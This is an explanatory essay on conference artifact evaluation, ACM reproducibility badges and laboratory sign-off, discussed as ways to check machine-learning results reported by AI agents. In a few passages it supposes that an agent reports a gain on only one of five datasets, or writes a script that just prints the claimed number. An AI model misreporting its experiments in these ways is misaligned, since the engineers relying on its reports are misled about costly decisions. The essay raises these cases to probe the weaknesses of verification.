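# Artifact evaluation and reproducibility badges as a check on machine-learning experiments run by AI agents

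## What are artifact evaluation, badges and laboratory sign-off?

In artifact evaluation, a computer science conference asks volunteers to examine, and often run, the code and data behind a paper it has accepted. If the material meets a published standard, the paper gets a badge, usually a small mark on its first page. Conferences designed the practice for human experimenters, but AI agents now run experiments too, and someone has to decide whether to rely on the results.

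In an agent-run experiment, an AI agent does most of the coding, execution and write-up. For example, an agent at a machine-learning laboratory writes a training script, runs it overnight and reports that a new training method raises a model's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Nobody watched the agent work, and an engineer must now decide whether to use the method in a much larger and more expensive run.

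The engineer can have someone else rerun the script on the same data and compare the new figure with the old one. This is called re-execution. Or she can ask a named person to sign for the experiment and take responsibility for it if the report turns out to be false. Computer science conferences have organised re-runs since 2008. Regulators of drugs and chemicals have required signatures since the late 1970s, under rules called good laboratory practice (GLP).

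### Artifacts and the people who examine them

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many computing conference proceedings. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated. In the agent's experiment, the artifacts would include the training script, the configuration file, the dataset, the trained model, the log and the script that computed the accuracy. The tutorial *Artifact Evaluations for Stronger Research Results* (Beyer and Winter, 2025) also counts documentation, mathematical proofs and audio or video recordings.

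An artifact evaluation committee (AEC) of volunteers, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, examines the artifact, usually starting after the conference has accepted the paper. The depth of the review varies widely. The Web Conference's *Call for Artifact Badging* for 2026 offers only a "light review" that can earn a badge for putting the material online, while other committees try to reproduce the paper's main results. Readers therefore don't learn much from hearing that a paper "passed artifact evaluation" unless they also know which badge it received.

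### From repeatability checks to common badges

In 2008, SIGMOD, a database research conference, became the first in its field to offer to run authors' programs. Authors who agreed sent in code, data and instructions. A small committee, separate from the paper reviewers, tried to repeat the experiments, and authors could mention a success in the printed paper. Authors accepted the offer for 288 of the 436 submitted papers, according to Manolescu, Afanasiev and colleagues in *The Repeatability Experiment of SIGMOD 2008*. The committee had time for 64 of these papers, 53 accepted and 11 rejected. It repeated every experiment in 33 of the 64, some in 20 and none in 11.

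Of those 11 failures, five programs broke down while running, three needed hardware that the committee lacked, two needed software that it could not get, and one would not install. None of the failures came from a completed experiment that contradicted its paper. One author had complained that because his program was deterministic, a second run would not reveal an error. Manolescu and colleagues thought he had misunderstood the exercise, which was meant to establish only that the code gave similar results when another person ran it, not whether the experiments were right.

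Software engineering adopted artifact evaluation in 2011, when ESEC/FSE, a joint meeting of two conferences, set up the first such committee at a major software conference. Krishnamurthi, one of the organisers, describes the results in the memo *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences*. The organisers contacted authors about all 34 accepted papers. Twenty-one replied, 16 said they would submit an artifact, and 14 did. Among those who did not submit, one had lost a disk, another could not get permission from their lawyers in time, and a third had published papers about their tool for three years without releasing it. The 12 committee members judged that seven of the 14 artifacts met or exceeded expectations. Authors fixed some of the others within a day or two (one student had sent the wrong version), but by then the committee had disbanded.

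Artifact evaluation was introduced partly because fields centred on software were reviewing papers without evaluating the software behind them, which Krishnamurthi (2012) found ironic. The paper reviewers of 2011 seem to have agreed. For 29 of the 58 papers they discussed, every reviewer thought that an artifact evaluation would have answered important questions. Krishnamurthi warned that the figure may be a little high because he and his fellow organisers were in the room when the reviewers voted.

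Neither ESEC nor FSE seems to have repeated the trial in 2012. Other conferences adopted the idea in 2013, including OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages. Blackburn and Hauswirth, who chaired OOPSLA's first artifact evaluation committee, published the materials they had prepared for it in *Artifact Evaluation Artifact* (2013), including the badge that OOPSLA authors could put on the front page of a paper. Their stated goal was to help others build on a paper's contributions, which is different from catching errors in it. The criteria at the time fitted that goal, since an artifact had to be consistent with the paper, as complete as possible, well documented and easy to reuse. Beyer and Winter point out that using one badge for all these criteria is a problem, because a rough prototype may be hard to reuse but still good enough to reproduce a result.

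ACM split the single mark into several badges. In *Incentivizing reproducibility*, a letter in Communications of the ACM, Boisvert (2016) announced common badges for any ACM conference or journal that wanted them, and counted 11 major conferences that had run formal evaluations since 2011. He conceded that repeating a result with the authors' own artifacts is weak confirmation but defended it as a first step. The chart in Beyer and Winter's tutorial lists 20 conferences by 2023 in software engineering and programming languages alone.

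### What each badge requires

Version 1.1 of ACM's scheme, in force since 2020, has five badges in three categories. Abrahão, Mendez and Louridas (2021) list all five definitions in *FSE 2021 Artifact Evaluation Track*. The table summarizes them and shows what each badge does not cover.

| Category | Badge | What it requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Evaluated | Functional | Documented, consistent, complete and exercisable material, with appropriate evidence of verification and validation | Public release; agreement with the paper's numbers |
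| Artifacts Evaluated | Reusable | Everything under Functional, plus documentation and structure careful enough for others to reuse and repurpose the material | Public release; agreement with the paper's numbers |
| Artifacts Available | Available | Relevant material in a public archival repository, with a link and a unique identifier | Complete or working material |
| Results Validated | Reproduced | Another team has obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts | Identical numbers |
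| Results Validated | Replicated | Another team has obtained the main results without the authors' artifacts | Identical numbers |

The four adjectives under Functional have fixed meanings. "Documented" means the package has an inventory and enough description for a stranger to use it. "Consistent" means the material belongs to the paper and contributes to its main results. "Complete" means the package includes every relevant component as far as possible; authors may leave out proprietary parts, but should say how to get them and should supply stand-ins for proprietary data. "Exercisable" means the scripts run and an evaluator can open and manipulate the data. The agent's training script could meet all four conditions, and so earn the Functional badge, but still produce a gain of 0.3 points instead of 1.2.

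ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that closely follows ACM's scheme, will in principle give the Available badge even to an artifact that partly contradicts its paper, so long as the contradiction is relevant. But it requires a repository with a plan for permanent access and a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers also give to articles. Venues disagree about what counts as permanent. Beyer and Winter rule out GitHub, where most programmers keep their code, while the checklist for SOSP 2023, an operating systems conference, accepts a public website if the authors point to a specific version of the code (sysartifacts, *Badges*).

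The engineer would want to see the Reproduced badge, but venues differ most in how they interpret it, so two papers with this badge may have faced quite different tests. ACM's text refers to "a subsequent study" by other people, which Beyer and Winter take to mean a study by other authors. ETAPS warns its committees that a short evaluation may not amount to such a study, and that ordinary evaluation can never earn the Replicated badge, because evaluators by definition work with the authors' material. By contrast, the systems conference EuroSys had its committee members test the results themselves in 2021. Under the rules in sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, they were to obtain the main results on the authors' setup or a comparable one, and award the Reproduced badge if those results were consistent with the paper's main claims.

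No venue expects the second set of numbers to match the first exactly. ACM requires them to agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, though it gives no figure, and any difference should leave the paper's main claims standing. A re-run of the agent's experiment that showed a gain of 1.1 points would presumably pass and one that showed no gain would presumably fail, but someone has to judge the results in between. The SOSP checklist also requires authors to document their scripts so that evaluators can see that each one corresponds to a claim because, as sysartifacts puts it, "merely producing the right output is not enough". This condition seems particularly well suited to agents, since a script that simply printed "1.2" would agree perfectly with the original result.

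### How "reproduced" and "replicated" changed places

ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so older badges issued under version 1.0 use the words with the opposite meanings. In the current usage, if a colleague runs the agent's script and data on another machine and finds a gain of 1.1 points, he has reproduced the result. If another colleague reads only the agent's description of the method, writes her own code, assembles her own data and also finds a gain, she has replicated it.

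The old usage drew on the vocabulary of physical measurement, but physicists, astronomers and others who do science by computer had used the words the opposite way for more than two decades. Barba, who recounts the change in *Trustworthy computational evidence through transparency and reproducibility* (2021), co-chaired a working group at the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a standards body for publishers and libraries, that asked ACM in July 2019 to switch. ACM agreed, although about 188 published items already carried the "Results Replicated" badge. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), badges from before mid-May 2020 count as version 1.0 and later ones as version 1.1.

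Barba also gives a real example of both activities. After the LIGO collaboration announced the discovery of gravitational waves in 2016, independent teams analysed its data with different code and confirmed the finding, which she calls replication. On a strict reading, this doesn't quite meet ACM's definition, because the data were LIGO's own. No group published an attempt to reproduce the original analysis with LIGO's own code until 2020, and that group succeeded with difficulty. The original paper did not give the exact version of the code, the script for the final figure was not public, and the workflow fetched data from proprietary servers. The group also needed unpublished notes from a member of the original team, who became a co-author, so the reproduction was not fully independent.

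The exchange of terms left inconsistent definitions in some documents. The FSE guidelines of March 2021, by Abrahão and colleagues, define the badges in the new sense in a table but explain them in the old sense two pages later, with worked examples to match. ACM's archived page for version 1.0 also contradicts itself. Its general definition of reproducibility has an independent group using the authors' artifacts, while its badge for reproduced results forbids their use. The version number on a badge is therefore a safer guide to its meaning than the badge's name.

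### Laboratory sign-off

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) applies to laboratory experiments on animals, plants, microorganisms or parts of these, done to determine whether a product is safe, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Nonclinical Laboratories Inspected under Good Laboratory Practices*. The products include drugs, food additives, medical devices and, in other jurisdictions, pesticides and industrial chemicals. In the 1970s, FDA inspectors found that some studies submitted by companies did not follow acceptable practice, so their data could not always support a judgement of safety. The agency issued its GLP regulations in December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979, according to *Part I* of its background on laboratory monitoring. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, says more bluntly that GLP was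 a response to fraudulent safety studies. It published its own principles in 1981 so that member countries could accept one another's test data, and the European Union has written them into law.

Under these rules, every study has a study director, a scientist with overall responsibility for its conduct and its report. In the OECD version, which FDA's *Organization & Personnel* sets beside the American rules, the director signs and dates the final report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data. A quality assurance unit, independent of the people who run the study, inspects the work as it goes on, checks the report against the raw data, and signs a statement listing the dates of its inspections. Neither the director nor the unit is required to repeat the experiment. OECD's *Good laboratory practice and compliance monitoring* describes GLP as a "managerial quality control system",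 which is about right, because it governs how an organisation plans, performs, records and archives its studies.

Claims about a model's accuracy carry no such duty, and a badge does not create one. ACM calls artifact review "completely optional" for its conferences and journals, and recommends that authors also be free to decline it. The International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA) promises in its 2026 call that submitting an artifact is voluntary and will not affect the decision on the paper. One partial exception is SC, the main supercomputing conference, which made a written description of artifacts compulsory for all papers in 2019, when Barba was its reproducibility chair. The evaluation itself was still optional three years later, according to SC22's *AD AE Appendix Process Badges*.

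A badge also applies to only one paper and gives no information about the authors' next experiment. A GLP laboratory, by contrast, must keep staff training records, a master schedule of all its studies and an archive, and the regulator inspects these. No one on an evaluation committee is accountable for the paper's result. The FSE guidelines make the assigned members "personally responsible" for their reviews, but Abrahão and colleagues mean the fairness and accuracy of the badge decision. FDA relies on documented compliance when it judges whether safety data are acceptable, and it can disqualify a laboratory, whereas authors whose artifact fails lose only the badge. The seven artifacts that fell short at ESEC/FSE in 2011 all belonged to papers that the conference had already accepted.

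## What does an evaluation committee do, and how deeply does it check?

EuroSys, a large conference on computer systems, has evaluated artifacts since 2021. In *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*, D’Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025) describe the process and its problems from their experience as chairs. EuroSys offers three of ACM's badges: Available, Functional and Reproduced. Authors choose which to apply for, and evaluators need to consider only those.

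### From acceptance to badge

Suppose EuroSys has accepted a paper about a system that is as accurate as the best existing ones at some task but needs only half the storage, which is the sample claim in EuroSys' *Artifact Appendix Template*. In the autumn 2025 round, authors had only 13 days after acceptance to submit an artifact, so EuroSys' *Call for Artifacts* for 2026 encourages them to start preparing while the paper is still under review.

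The authors submit the paper, a link to the packaged code and data, and an appendix. EuroSys' *Artifact Packaging* limits the appendix to two pages and requires it to list the hardware and software needed, the time and resources for the experiments, and the major claims that the artifact can reproduce. The template numbers the claims and links each one to one or more experiments. Experiment E1 supports the storage claim, C1, and takes 30 minutes of an evaluator's time and an hour of computing. Experiments E2 and E3 support C2, a claim that the system found new bugs in other software. For each experiment, the authors explain how to prepare it, run it and interpret the results.

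Evaluators bid for artifacts in areas they know, and each artifact typically gets three or four evaluators. In 2025 they had a week for a preliminary check that organisers call "kick the tires". The *Evaluator Guide*, written by EuroSys's 2022 chairs (Crooks, Pirelli and colleagues), gives them eight questions to answer. Evaluators identify the paper's central claims, work out how the artifact relates to each, and skim the documentation to see whether they can follow the code. They confirm that they have the right hardware, install the artifact and run one simple experiment to completion. They also decide what results they expect from the full experiments before running them.

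Many artifacts have problems at this stage. *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (Keahey, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) lists common faults that authors and evaluators described at a November 2024 workshop. Authors forget to mention the hardware they used, leave out software that was already on their own machines, or write the name of a particular computer into the code. At OOPSLA, the programming languages conference, several artifacts that supposedly needed only a Unix-like system failed badly on Macs, according to the conference's 2024 instructions.

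When something breaks, the evaluator asks the other evaluators whether they have the same problem, and then asks the authors. All messages go through HotCRP, a website for managing conference reviews, which hides the evaluators' names. To stay anonymous, an evaluator who logs in to the authors' computer has to remove her name from her login key. EuroSys also asks authors not to embed tracking tools in the artifact's website.

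In autumn 2025 the evaluators then had 13 days for the full evaluation. They run the experiments and compare the results with the claims in the appendix, but according to the guide, "merely running the code is not enough". They should also read the code until they are confident that it does what the paper describes, though they don't need to understand every line. D'Elia and colleagues don't report how often evaluators follow this demanding instruction.

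Each evaluator writes a review that gives a yes or no for every badge requested, with reasons. Authors see the review immediately and can repair the artifact, and the evaluator can change the decision until the deadline. Crooks and colleagues tell evaluators to refuse a badge only if time runs out or the authors are unresponsive or unreasonable. But evaluators should not spend hours debugging, and they can turn down tedious work. If a claim needed 50 data points, and each required editing five configuration files and running four commands on three machines, the evaluator could ask the authors to automate the procedure.

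Finally, the evaluators agree on the badges. In 2022 one of them led the discussion of each artifact and wrote a public summary of the reviews. For our storage paper, the decision would come 33 days after acceptance, leaving the authors four more days to finish the paper, with an appendix at the end and any badges on the first page. The authors also put the artifact in a public repository, which can introduce new errors. D’Elia and colleagues saw several authors accidentally delete key scripts or data while tidying up for publication, which only thorough reviewers noticed.

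A badge therefore describes the artifact after repairs. This suits a conference that wants usable code, and EuroSys's report on its 2022 evaluation says that in several cases the process improved both the artifact and the paper. It is less useful for learning how often researchers' code fails when someone else first tries to run it. Keahey and colleagues ask whether an artifact that runs only with a lot of help from its authors is reproducible in practice.

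### How much work goes into it

EuroSys committees averaged 64 members between 2021 and 2025. The 2025 committee had 98 members according to the text of the chairs' report and 93 according to its appendix (the average fits the lower figure). Each artifact received about three reviews, and most evaluators handled one to three artifacts. In 2022, 65 evaluators wrote 116 reviews and about 1,000 comments on 33 artifacts, an average of roughly 30 comments and 3,600 words per artifact.

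The time available for evaluation has shrunk. In 2021 the main round allowed 60 days between artifact submission and the badge decision, although another round that year allowed only 25. The four rounds from 2022 to spring 2024 allowed between 42 and 47 days, and the next three, ending in autumn 2025, allowed between 18 and 20. Evaluation has to fit between paper acceptance and the deadline for final versions. Organisers can't easily move the deadline later, because publishers need the final versions on time, or accept papers earlier, because the growing number of submissions already keeps the paper reviewers busy.

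D'Elia and colleagues suggest that authors start preparing artifacts once their papers survive the first round of review, though some would then prepare artifacts for papers the conference later rejects. The only lasting remedy they foresee is to separate evaluation from the publication deadline. The 2022 chairs had already considered letting authors apply after the conference.

Other conferences have similarly short evaluation periods. OSDI and ATC, two systems conferences that ran their evaluations together in 2024, gave evaluators 16 days. At SC24, the main supercomputing conference that year, evaluators received the final artifacts on August 16 and the conference issued badge decisions on August 23. Those dates are a week apart, although Keahey and colleagues call this a 13-day window.

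The EuroSys chairs report evaluation time in days rather than hours. The best figure in hours comes from a survey of evaluators by the SC21 chairs. According to Keahey and colleagues, those evaluators spent an average of 13 hours on each artifact and handled 3.5 artifacts each, or 40 to 50 hours of work per person. If EuroSys artifacts took as long, three evaluators would together spend about 40 hours on each one. This estimate is rough because the SC21 figure comes from one survey, at a conference where experiments often need very large machines. One estimate at the 2024 workshop was that evaluating a single artifact can take longer than reviewing six papers.

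The instructions to authors imply a much lighter job. POPL, another programming languages conference, told authors in 2024 to aim for an evaluation of no more than a few hours and to expect to spend two or three working days on packaging. According to a SOSP checklist on sysartifacts, the evaluator's active time should not exceed a few minutes if nothing needs debugging. Debugging presumably accounts for some of the gap between these targets and the 13 hours at SC21.

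EuroSys attracts mainly senior graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as evaluators, while sysartifacts' *Call for Evaluators* for SOSP 2026 says the job especially suits people in the first or second year of a PhD. Few evaluators stay for long, and only 11 members of EuroSys's 2025 committee had also served in 2024. The chairs usually change every year too, and they leave their successors no written record of the awkward cases they had to decide. Two security conferences, NDSS and USENIX Security, appoint chairs for overlapping two-year terms to avoid losing this knowledge, but fewer people are willing to serve for that long.

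### Where the check is shallow

The biggest weakness is probably that the authors write the list of claims. D'Elia and colleagues say that committees usually award badges after evaluating only some of a paper's experiments, and that nothing guarantees those experiments cover all of its claims. Several times, evaluators asked why the artifact omitted a part of the paper they considered important. The chairs found it hard to judge such complaints because they did not know the paper well enough.

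A paper's reviewers have a clear idea of what its artifact ought to support, but conferences normally give them no way to tell the evaluators. At EuroSys 2022, the reviewers' committee summarized the major claims of some papers, and the chairs passed the summaries on to the evaluators. Evaluators said the summaries helped them decide which claims to reproduce, although they sometimes had trouble matching them to the authors' own lists of claims. For future years, D'Elia and colleagues propose adding a box to the review form for the results that the artifact should reproduce.

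Suppose an AI agent tests its new training method on five datasets, finds a gain on one, and writes an appendix that lists only that dataset. An evaluator who followed the appendix would confirm the gain. She would discover the problem only if she noticed the other four runs in the code, or if someone who understood the research question had told her what to look for.

Evaluators may also run much less than the full experiment. For the Functional badge, EuroSys and many other venues require only a minimal working example. cTuning, which published the evaluation rules for the computer architecture conference MICRO in 2024, usually asks authors for a small sample dataset that can validate at least some of the results. SysTEX, a workshop on secure computing hardware, counts software as exercisable if evaluators verify that it builds. An agent's training script could pass such tests after processing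 a few hundred examples, without showing whether the full run gives the reported accuracy.

Long experiments also make the Reproduced badge harder to award. cTuning warns that awarding it may not be possible when model training takes weeks or months. For EuroSys 2025, sysartifacts' *Artifact Packaging* let authors ask to submit a detailed screen recording if the results took more than 24 hours to produce. A recording may show that the software exists and does something plausible, but the evaluator has not run the software herself.

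Crooks and colleagues tell evaluators to use their own machine if possible, then any special hardware they have access to, a research cloud, the authors' machines and, as a last resort, a commercial cloud at the authors' expense. In 2022 many authors offered access to their own hardware, especially when the artifact needed unusual components. D'Elia and colleagues find it "baffling" that some results may be reproducible only on the authors' machines, and they worry about the objectivity of such tests. An evaluator working on the authors' machine can't easily rule out that the result depends on a file or setting missing from the published package.

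Machine learning makes the hardware problem worse because many artifacts now need powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which research groups have to share and often can't afford to rent just for an evaluation. The EuroSys chairs expect the shortage to become more pressing. They suggest that conferences announce in advance what hardware evaluators have, so that authors can design a smaller version of the experiment to fit it or provide access to more powerful hardware. The smaller version would be easier to check, but a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

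The guide also tells evaluators that they need not assess the paper's soundness, because its reviewers have already accepted it, but that they should tell the chairs if they happen to find a technical flaw. If an experiment accidentally trained a model on its own test questions, running it again would produce the same inflated score and would not reveal the mistake, though the evaluator might spot it while reading the code.

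The final badge does not show most of these differences. In 2022, some EuroSys evaluators complained that the badges, especially Reproduced, were too "binary". The chairs conceded that readers may think the committee fully reproduced every claim when it did not, and hoped that the public review summaries would help.

### The same badge at different conferences

ACM's definitions leave many decisions to the organisers. D'Elia and colleagues describe a "hidden curriculum" of criteria that people learn only by going through several evaluations. The rules of EuroSys, OOPSLA and Euro-Par, a conference on parallel and high-performance computing, differ widely on what counts as reproducing a paper's results.

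| | EuroSys | OOPSLA | Euro-Par |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Computer systems | Programming languages | Parallel and high-performance computing |
| What evaluators should be able to reproduce | The main results, guided by the authors' list of claims | All claims, except minor ones that the authors have very good reasons to omit | At least a significant subset of the experimental results |
| Experiments that are too long or too large | A screen recording in special cases (2025 rules) | Small, representative inputs | Not every experiment has to run at full scale |

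OOPSLA looks like the strictest of the three. Its 2026 *Call for Artifacts* says that if a paper claims to outperform another tool and its authors ran that tool to get new numbers, the artifact should include that tool too. Evaluators may also change the inputs to find where the artifact stops working, which could expose a script that works only on the paper's examples. But when a full evaluation would take very long, evaluators "may or may not" reproduce the full results, and a reader can't tell from the badge alone whether they did.

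OOPSLA also limits contact with authors more than EuroSys does. Both allow open discussion during the preliminary check. OOPSLA then closes comments by default and reopens them only for small problems, while EuroSys evaluators can talk to authors until the evaluation ends. An OOPSLA badge may therefore be slightly stronger evidence that a stranger can use the artifact without help.

High-performance computing poses a special difficulty because the size of the machine is often part of the claim. An experiment may need hundreds or thousands of nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer), and Keahey and colleagues note that evaluators often lack the access that authors had. Euro-Par's "significant subset" is a sensible response, but someone still has to decide which results are significant. Keahey and colleagues also say that SC's chairs change the process every year, so evaluators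 have to learn it again.

The Functional badge varies even more. POPL did not offer the Reproduced badge in 2024, but it told evaluators to award Functional only if the artifact fully supported all the claims the paper had evaluated and gave results consistent with them. So a Functional badge from POPL may involve more re-running than a Reproduced badge elsewhere that is based on a handful of experiments. At SysTEX, even the higher Reusable badge can mean that the code runs and evaluators could reproduce at least some of the results.

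POPL aims for an acceptance rate near 100% and tells evaluators that their goal is not necessarily to find flaws, so its artifact evaluation is not especially severe in practice. D'Elia and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Hermann, Winter and Siegmund in which most evaluators in software engineering and programming languages found the process useful but had little consensus on what it should be.

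### Is a committee's run a "subsequent study"?

Conferences also disagree about whether an evaluation committee can award the Reproduced badge, because ACM's definition calls for "a subsequent study". Beyer and Winter favour the literal reading, under which a few days of volunteer work before the paper is published would probably not qualify.

EuroSys has looser badge rules, published on sysartifacts, under which the committee's own run counts. OOPSLA has done the same since 2024. MICRO keeps ACM's wording but warns that re-running a complex experiment may take too long, which suggests that a run by the committee would count.

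ICSE, the main software engineering conference, separates the two activities. Its *Call for Artifacts Submissions* for 2026 offers the Available and Reusable badges to newly accepted papers. The Reproduced and Replicated badges are for work that ICSE has already published, which leaves time for another team to carry out a real study. D'Elia and colleagues report that mobile systems conferences generally discourage reproducibility badges during artifact evaluation.

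The literal reading seems closer to what ACM wrote. Someone who conducts a study chooses what to test and publishes the findings under her own name, whereas an evaluator stays anonymous to the authors, follows their instructions and checks claims they selected, sometimes on their computer. But ACM's rule explicitly allows the second team to use the authors' materials, and when a committee runs the experiment, someone other than the authors is running it.

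The looser reading is also more practical. Few computer science papers re-examine earlier results, partly because conferences rarely encourage such work, so most papers would never have a chance at the badge under the literal rule. The engineer might reasonably prefer the committee's run to nothing, provided that nobody presents it as an independent study.

### Should committees verify results at all?

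Some researchers think that committees should not verify results. In 2023, systems researchers debated the future of artifact evaluation at HotOS, a workshop on operating systems. The three panellists included Krishnamurthi, who had helped to organise the first committee in software engineering. According to *HotOS XIX Panel Report* (De Viti, Pirelli and Anand, 2023), participants agreed that the main purpose should be to make artifacts available for others to reuse, not to check whether a paper's claims are reproducible. Most wondered whether to drop the reproducibility badge.

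Participants objected mainly to the time artifact evaluation takes. Authors may spend months preparing an artifact and evaluators also give up a lot of time, yet participants thought that neither group, made up largely of students, learned much from it. Most of the audience also judged the resulting reproductions to be well below the required standard. They doubted that first- and second-year students had the expertise to test results thoroughly, although such students could check that an artifact was available and worked. They also pointed out that evaluators who do a poor job face no consequences.

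Another complaint was that hardware is hard to evaluate. A group at ETH Zurich designed and built a research computer called Enzian, which was the main contribution of the group's 2022 paper at ASPLOS, a conference on computer architecture and systems. Evaluators could not download the machine, so the conference eventually adjusted its process to let them reproduce the results by remote access. This took a lot of work on both sides, and some participants feared that such obstacles would discourage students from working on hardware.

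The opposing view is that the purpose of artifact evaluation is verification. In a January 2026 talk to users of the Chameleon research cloud, Stoica defined it as verifying that the artifacts match the paper's description and can reproduce, or at least substantiate, its core claims. D'Elia and colleagues say the goal is to make science more trustworthy by ensuring that published results are accurate. They argue that peer review was never meant to establish whether a paper's data are real, which leaves room for human error and fraud.

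The two camps are closer than they appear from these statements. Pirelli co-wrote both the panel report and the EuroSys report. The EuroSys chairs want conferences to require available artifacts from academic authors, and later functional ones, but they consider reproducibility too elusive to require of every paper. The HotOS participants agreed that an artifact should provide what the paper promised, including its overall claims, and an evaluator can hardly confirm that without some verification. The camps differ on how much verification is worth the effort.

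How deeply an artifact evaluation committee (AEC) checks depends largely on how often published results are wrong. Someone at HotOS observed that psychology and other fields had turned to reproducibility after discovering fraud, and asked whether computer science had a similar problem. Most participants thought there was too little evidence of fraud to justify thorough checks, and one comment was that "there is no reason for the AECs to be the police". They expected some sloppiness at most, and thought a quick sanity check would be enough for that.

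That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a field that seldom re-runs its experiments will not find much evidence of fraud or error. It is still a reasonable defence of human researchers, who put their names and careers behind their papers, but it does not easily apply to an AI agent, which has no career to lose. The panel's complaint about quality applies to agents much better. If the engineer asks a hurried beginner to run the agent's script on the agent's machine and check the claims that the agent selected, she will pay for a re-run without learning whether to trust the result.

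## How many papers take part, and what draws or deters authors?

Artifact evaluation can only catch errors in work submitted to it. At the conferences with usable figures, between about a quarter and all of the papers take part, and far fewer earn the Reproduced badge. Because authors usually volunteer, the papers that take part may differ from the rest.

### Participation rates

*A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley and colleagues, 2022) made the broadest count, covering 3,650 papers from 64 editions of 12 software engineering and programming languages conferences from 2011 to 2020. Of these papers, 1,285 (35%) had a badge showing that their artifact had passed an evaluation. This figure excludes 71 papers with only the Available badge, which doesn't require an evaluation. The share of papers that took part must be slightly higher than 35%, since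 papers whose artifacts failed have no badge.

Many authors publish their code and data without asking a committee to evaluate them. Winter and colleagues found links to artifacts for half of the 2,294 papers that had no badge. Overall, they found links for 1,149 papers that had passed an evaluation and 1,215 that had not.

The gap was wider at FSE, a software engineering conference. Timperley, Herckis and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research*, looked at the 281 papers that FSE accepted from 2015 to 2018. They judged that 196 had an artifact, but authors submitted only 74 to the evaluation committee, which approved 64.

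Two published artifact rates for PLDI 2020, a programming languages conference, seem to conflict. Winter and colleagues say that about 90% of "eligible" papers came with artifacts, but they don't define "eligible". *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* (Baldassarre, Ernst and colleagues, 2021) gives the figure as 61 of 77 papers, or 79%. Winter and colleagues also count 77 papers for that year, so the rates probably differ because the 90% leaves out ineligible papers. If 61 papers were 90% of the eligible ones, about 68 were eligible and nine were not, perhaps because they were purely theoretical. The 79% figure is better for comparisons with other conferences because it includes every paper.

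| Conference | Papers | Papers that took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSE, 2015–2018 | 281 | 74 submitted an artifact | 26% |
| 64 conference editions, 2011–2020 | 3,650 | 1,285 passed an evaluation | 35% |
| EuroSys, 2021–2025 | 293 | 165 submitted an artifact | 56% |
| PLDI 2020 | 77 | 61 offered an artifact | 79% |
| ECOOP 2021 (programming languages) | 20 | 20 offered an artifact | 100% |

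More recent figures from computer security show rapid growth in the number of artifacts evaluated. NDSS evaluated 38 in 2024, according to secartifacts' *Results* for that year, then 63 in the 2025 edition and 114 in 2026. The share of authors taking part may not have grown, because the conference may also have accepted more papers. At EuroSys, artifact submissions rose from 22 in 2021 to 45 in 2025, but accepted papers rose from 38 to 85, so the share fell slightly.

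### A recount of EuroSys's badges

D'Elia and colleagues report that a mean of 58% of accepted EuroSys papers took part each year over five years. Across all five years, 165 of 293 papers took part, or 56%. The committees awarded them 161 Available badges, 136 Functional and 75 Reproduced.

The chairs' percentages for the Reproduced badge are inconsistent. In their introduction, they say that around 50% of accepted papers were "considered reproducible". Later they say that only 28% of accepted papers, or 47% of those evaluated, applied for the badge, and that about three-quarters of applicants received it, excluding 2023.

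The yearly counts in their appendix resolve the conflict by showing that 47% is the average share of evaluated papers that received the badge, not the share that applied. Dividing each year's awards by that year's success rate gives an estimate of the number of applicants.

| Year | Accepted papers | Artifacts submitted | Applied for Reproduced (estimate) | Received Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
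| 2021 | 38 | 22 | 19 | 14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 33 | 26 | 20 |
| 2023 | 54 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| 2024 | 71 | 33 | 17 | 12 |
| 2025 | 85 | 45 | 28 | 21 |
| Total | 293 | 165 | 110 | 75 |

Seventy-five papers earned the badge, or 26% of accepted papers, 45% of submitted artifacts and roughly 68% of applicants. The "around 50%" in the introduction is closer to the 55% of accepted papers with the Available badge.

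By the same recount, authors seem to have applied with about 20 of the 32 artifacts submitted in 2023, but only eight succeeded. D'Elia and colleagues instead describe a sharp fall in applications that year, which they attribute to long experiments, limited access to special hardware and poor packaging. Authors were still willing to apply, and those obstacles probably explain why so many applications failed.

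The Reproduced badge was even rarer elsewhere. Baldassarre and colleagues searched ACM's digital library in December 2020 and found 2,535 software engineering papers with badges. They put Reproduced at 5%, Replicated at 2% and Available at 43%. These figures are weak evidence of how many results could have been reproduced, because many conferences did not offer the Reproduced badge.

### What authors gain and what it costs them

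Timperley and colleagues surveyed authors of recent software engineering papers, and 153 of the 698 who received the invitation completed the questionnaire. Those who shared artifacts said they wanted to support their claims, explain technical details that did not fit in the paper and let others reuse their tools or data. Some shared because they considered it good practice. One said sharing had helped their papers reach more people.

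The main complaint was that preparing an artifact takes time that authors could use for their next paper. They have to clean up the code, write down what they had kept in their heads and make everything run on unfamiliar machines. Evaluation adds to this work, and one author who had never submitted an artifact said it sounded like "a lot of extra hassle". More work may come later, when users find bugs and the student who wrote the code has graduated.

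Some authors also feared that if they shared their artifacts, messy code would hurt their reputation, competitors would use their data to publish first, or someone would find a mistake. One respondent gave three reasons for withholding an artifact: they had run out of time, they were "scared the analysis is incorrect", and they wanted to save the material for another publication. The survey doesn't show how common these worries are, because Timperley and colleagues designed this part of the analysis to collect the full range of experiences, not to count them.

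Authors might accept the drawbacks if artifacts brought them more citations, but the evidence that they do is weak. Within each conference edition, Winter and colleagues compared papers with an evaluation badge, with only the Available badge, with an unbadged artifact, and with no artifact. Where paper length or open access affected citations, they compared only papers that were similar in that respect. After correcting for multiple tests, they found a significant difference at only two of the 64 editions, FSE 2014 and FSE 2019, where short papers with unbadged artifacts got more citations than short papers without artifacts. Evaluation badges made no significant difference at any edition.

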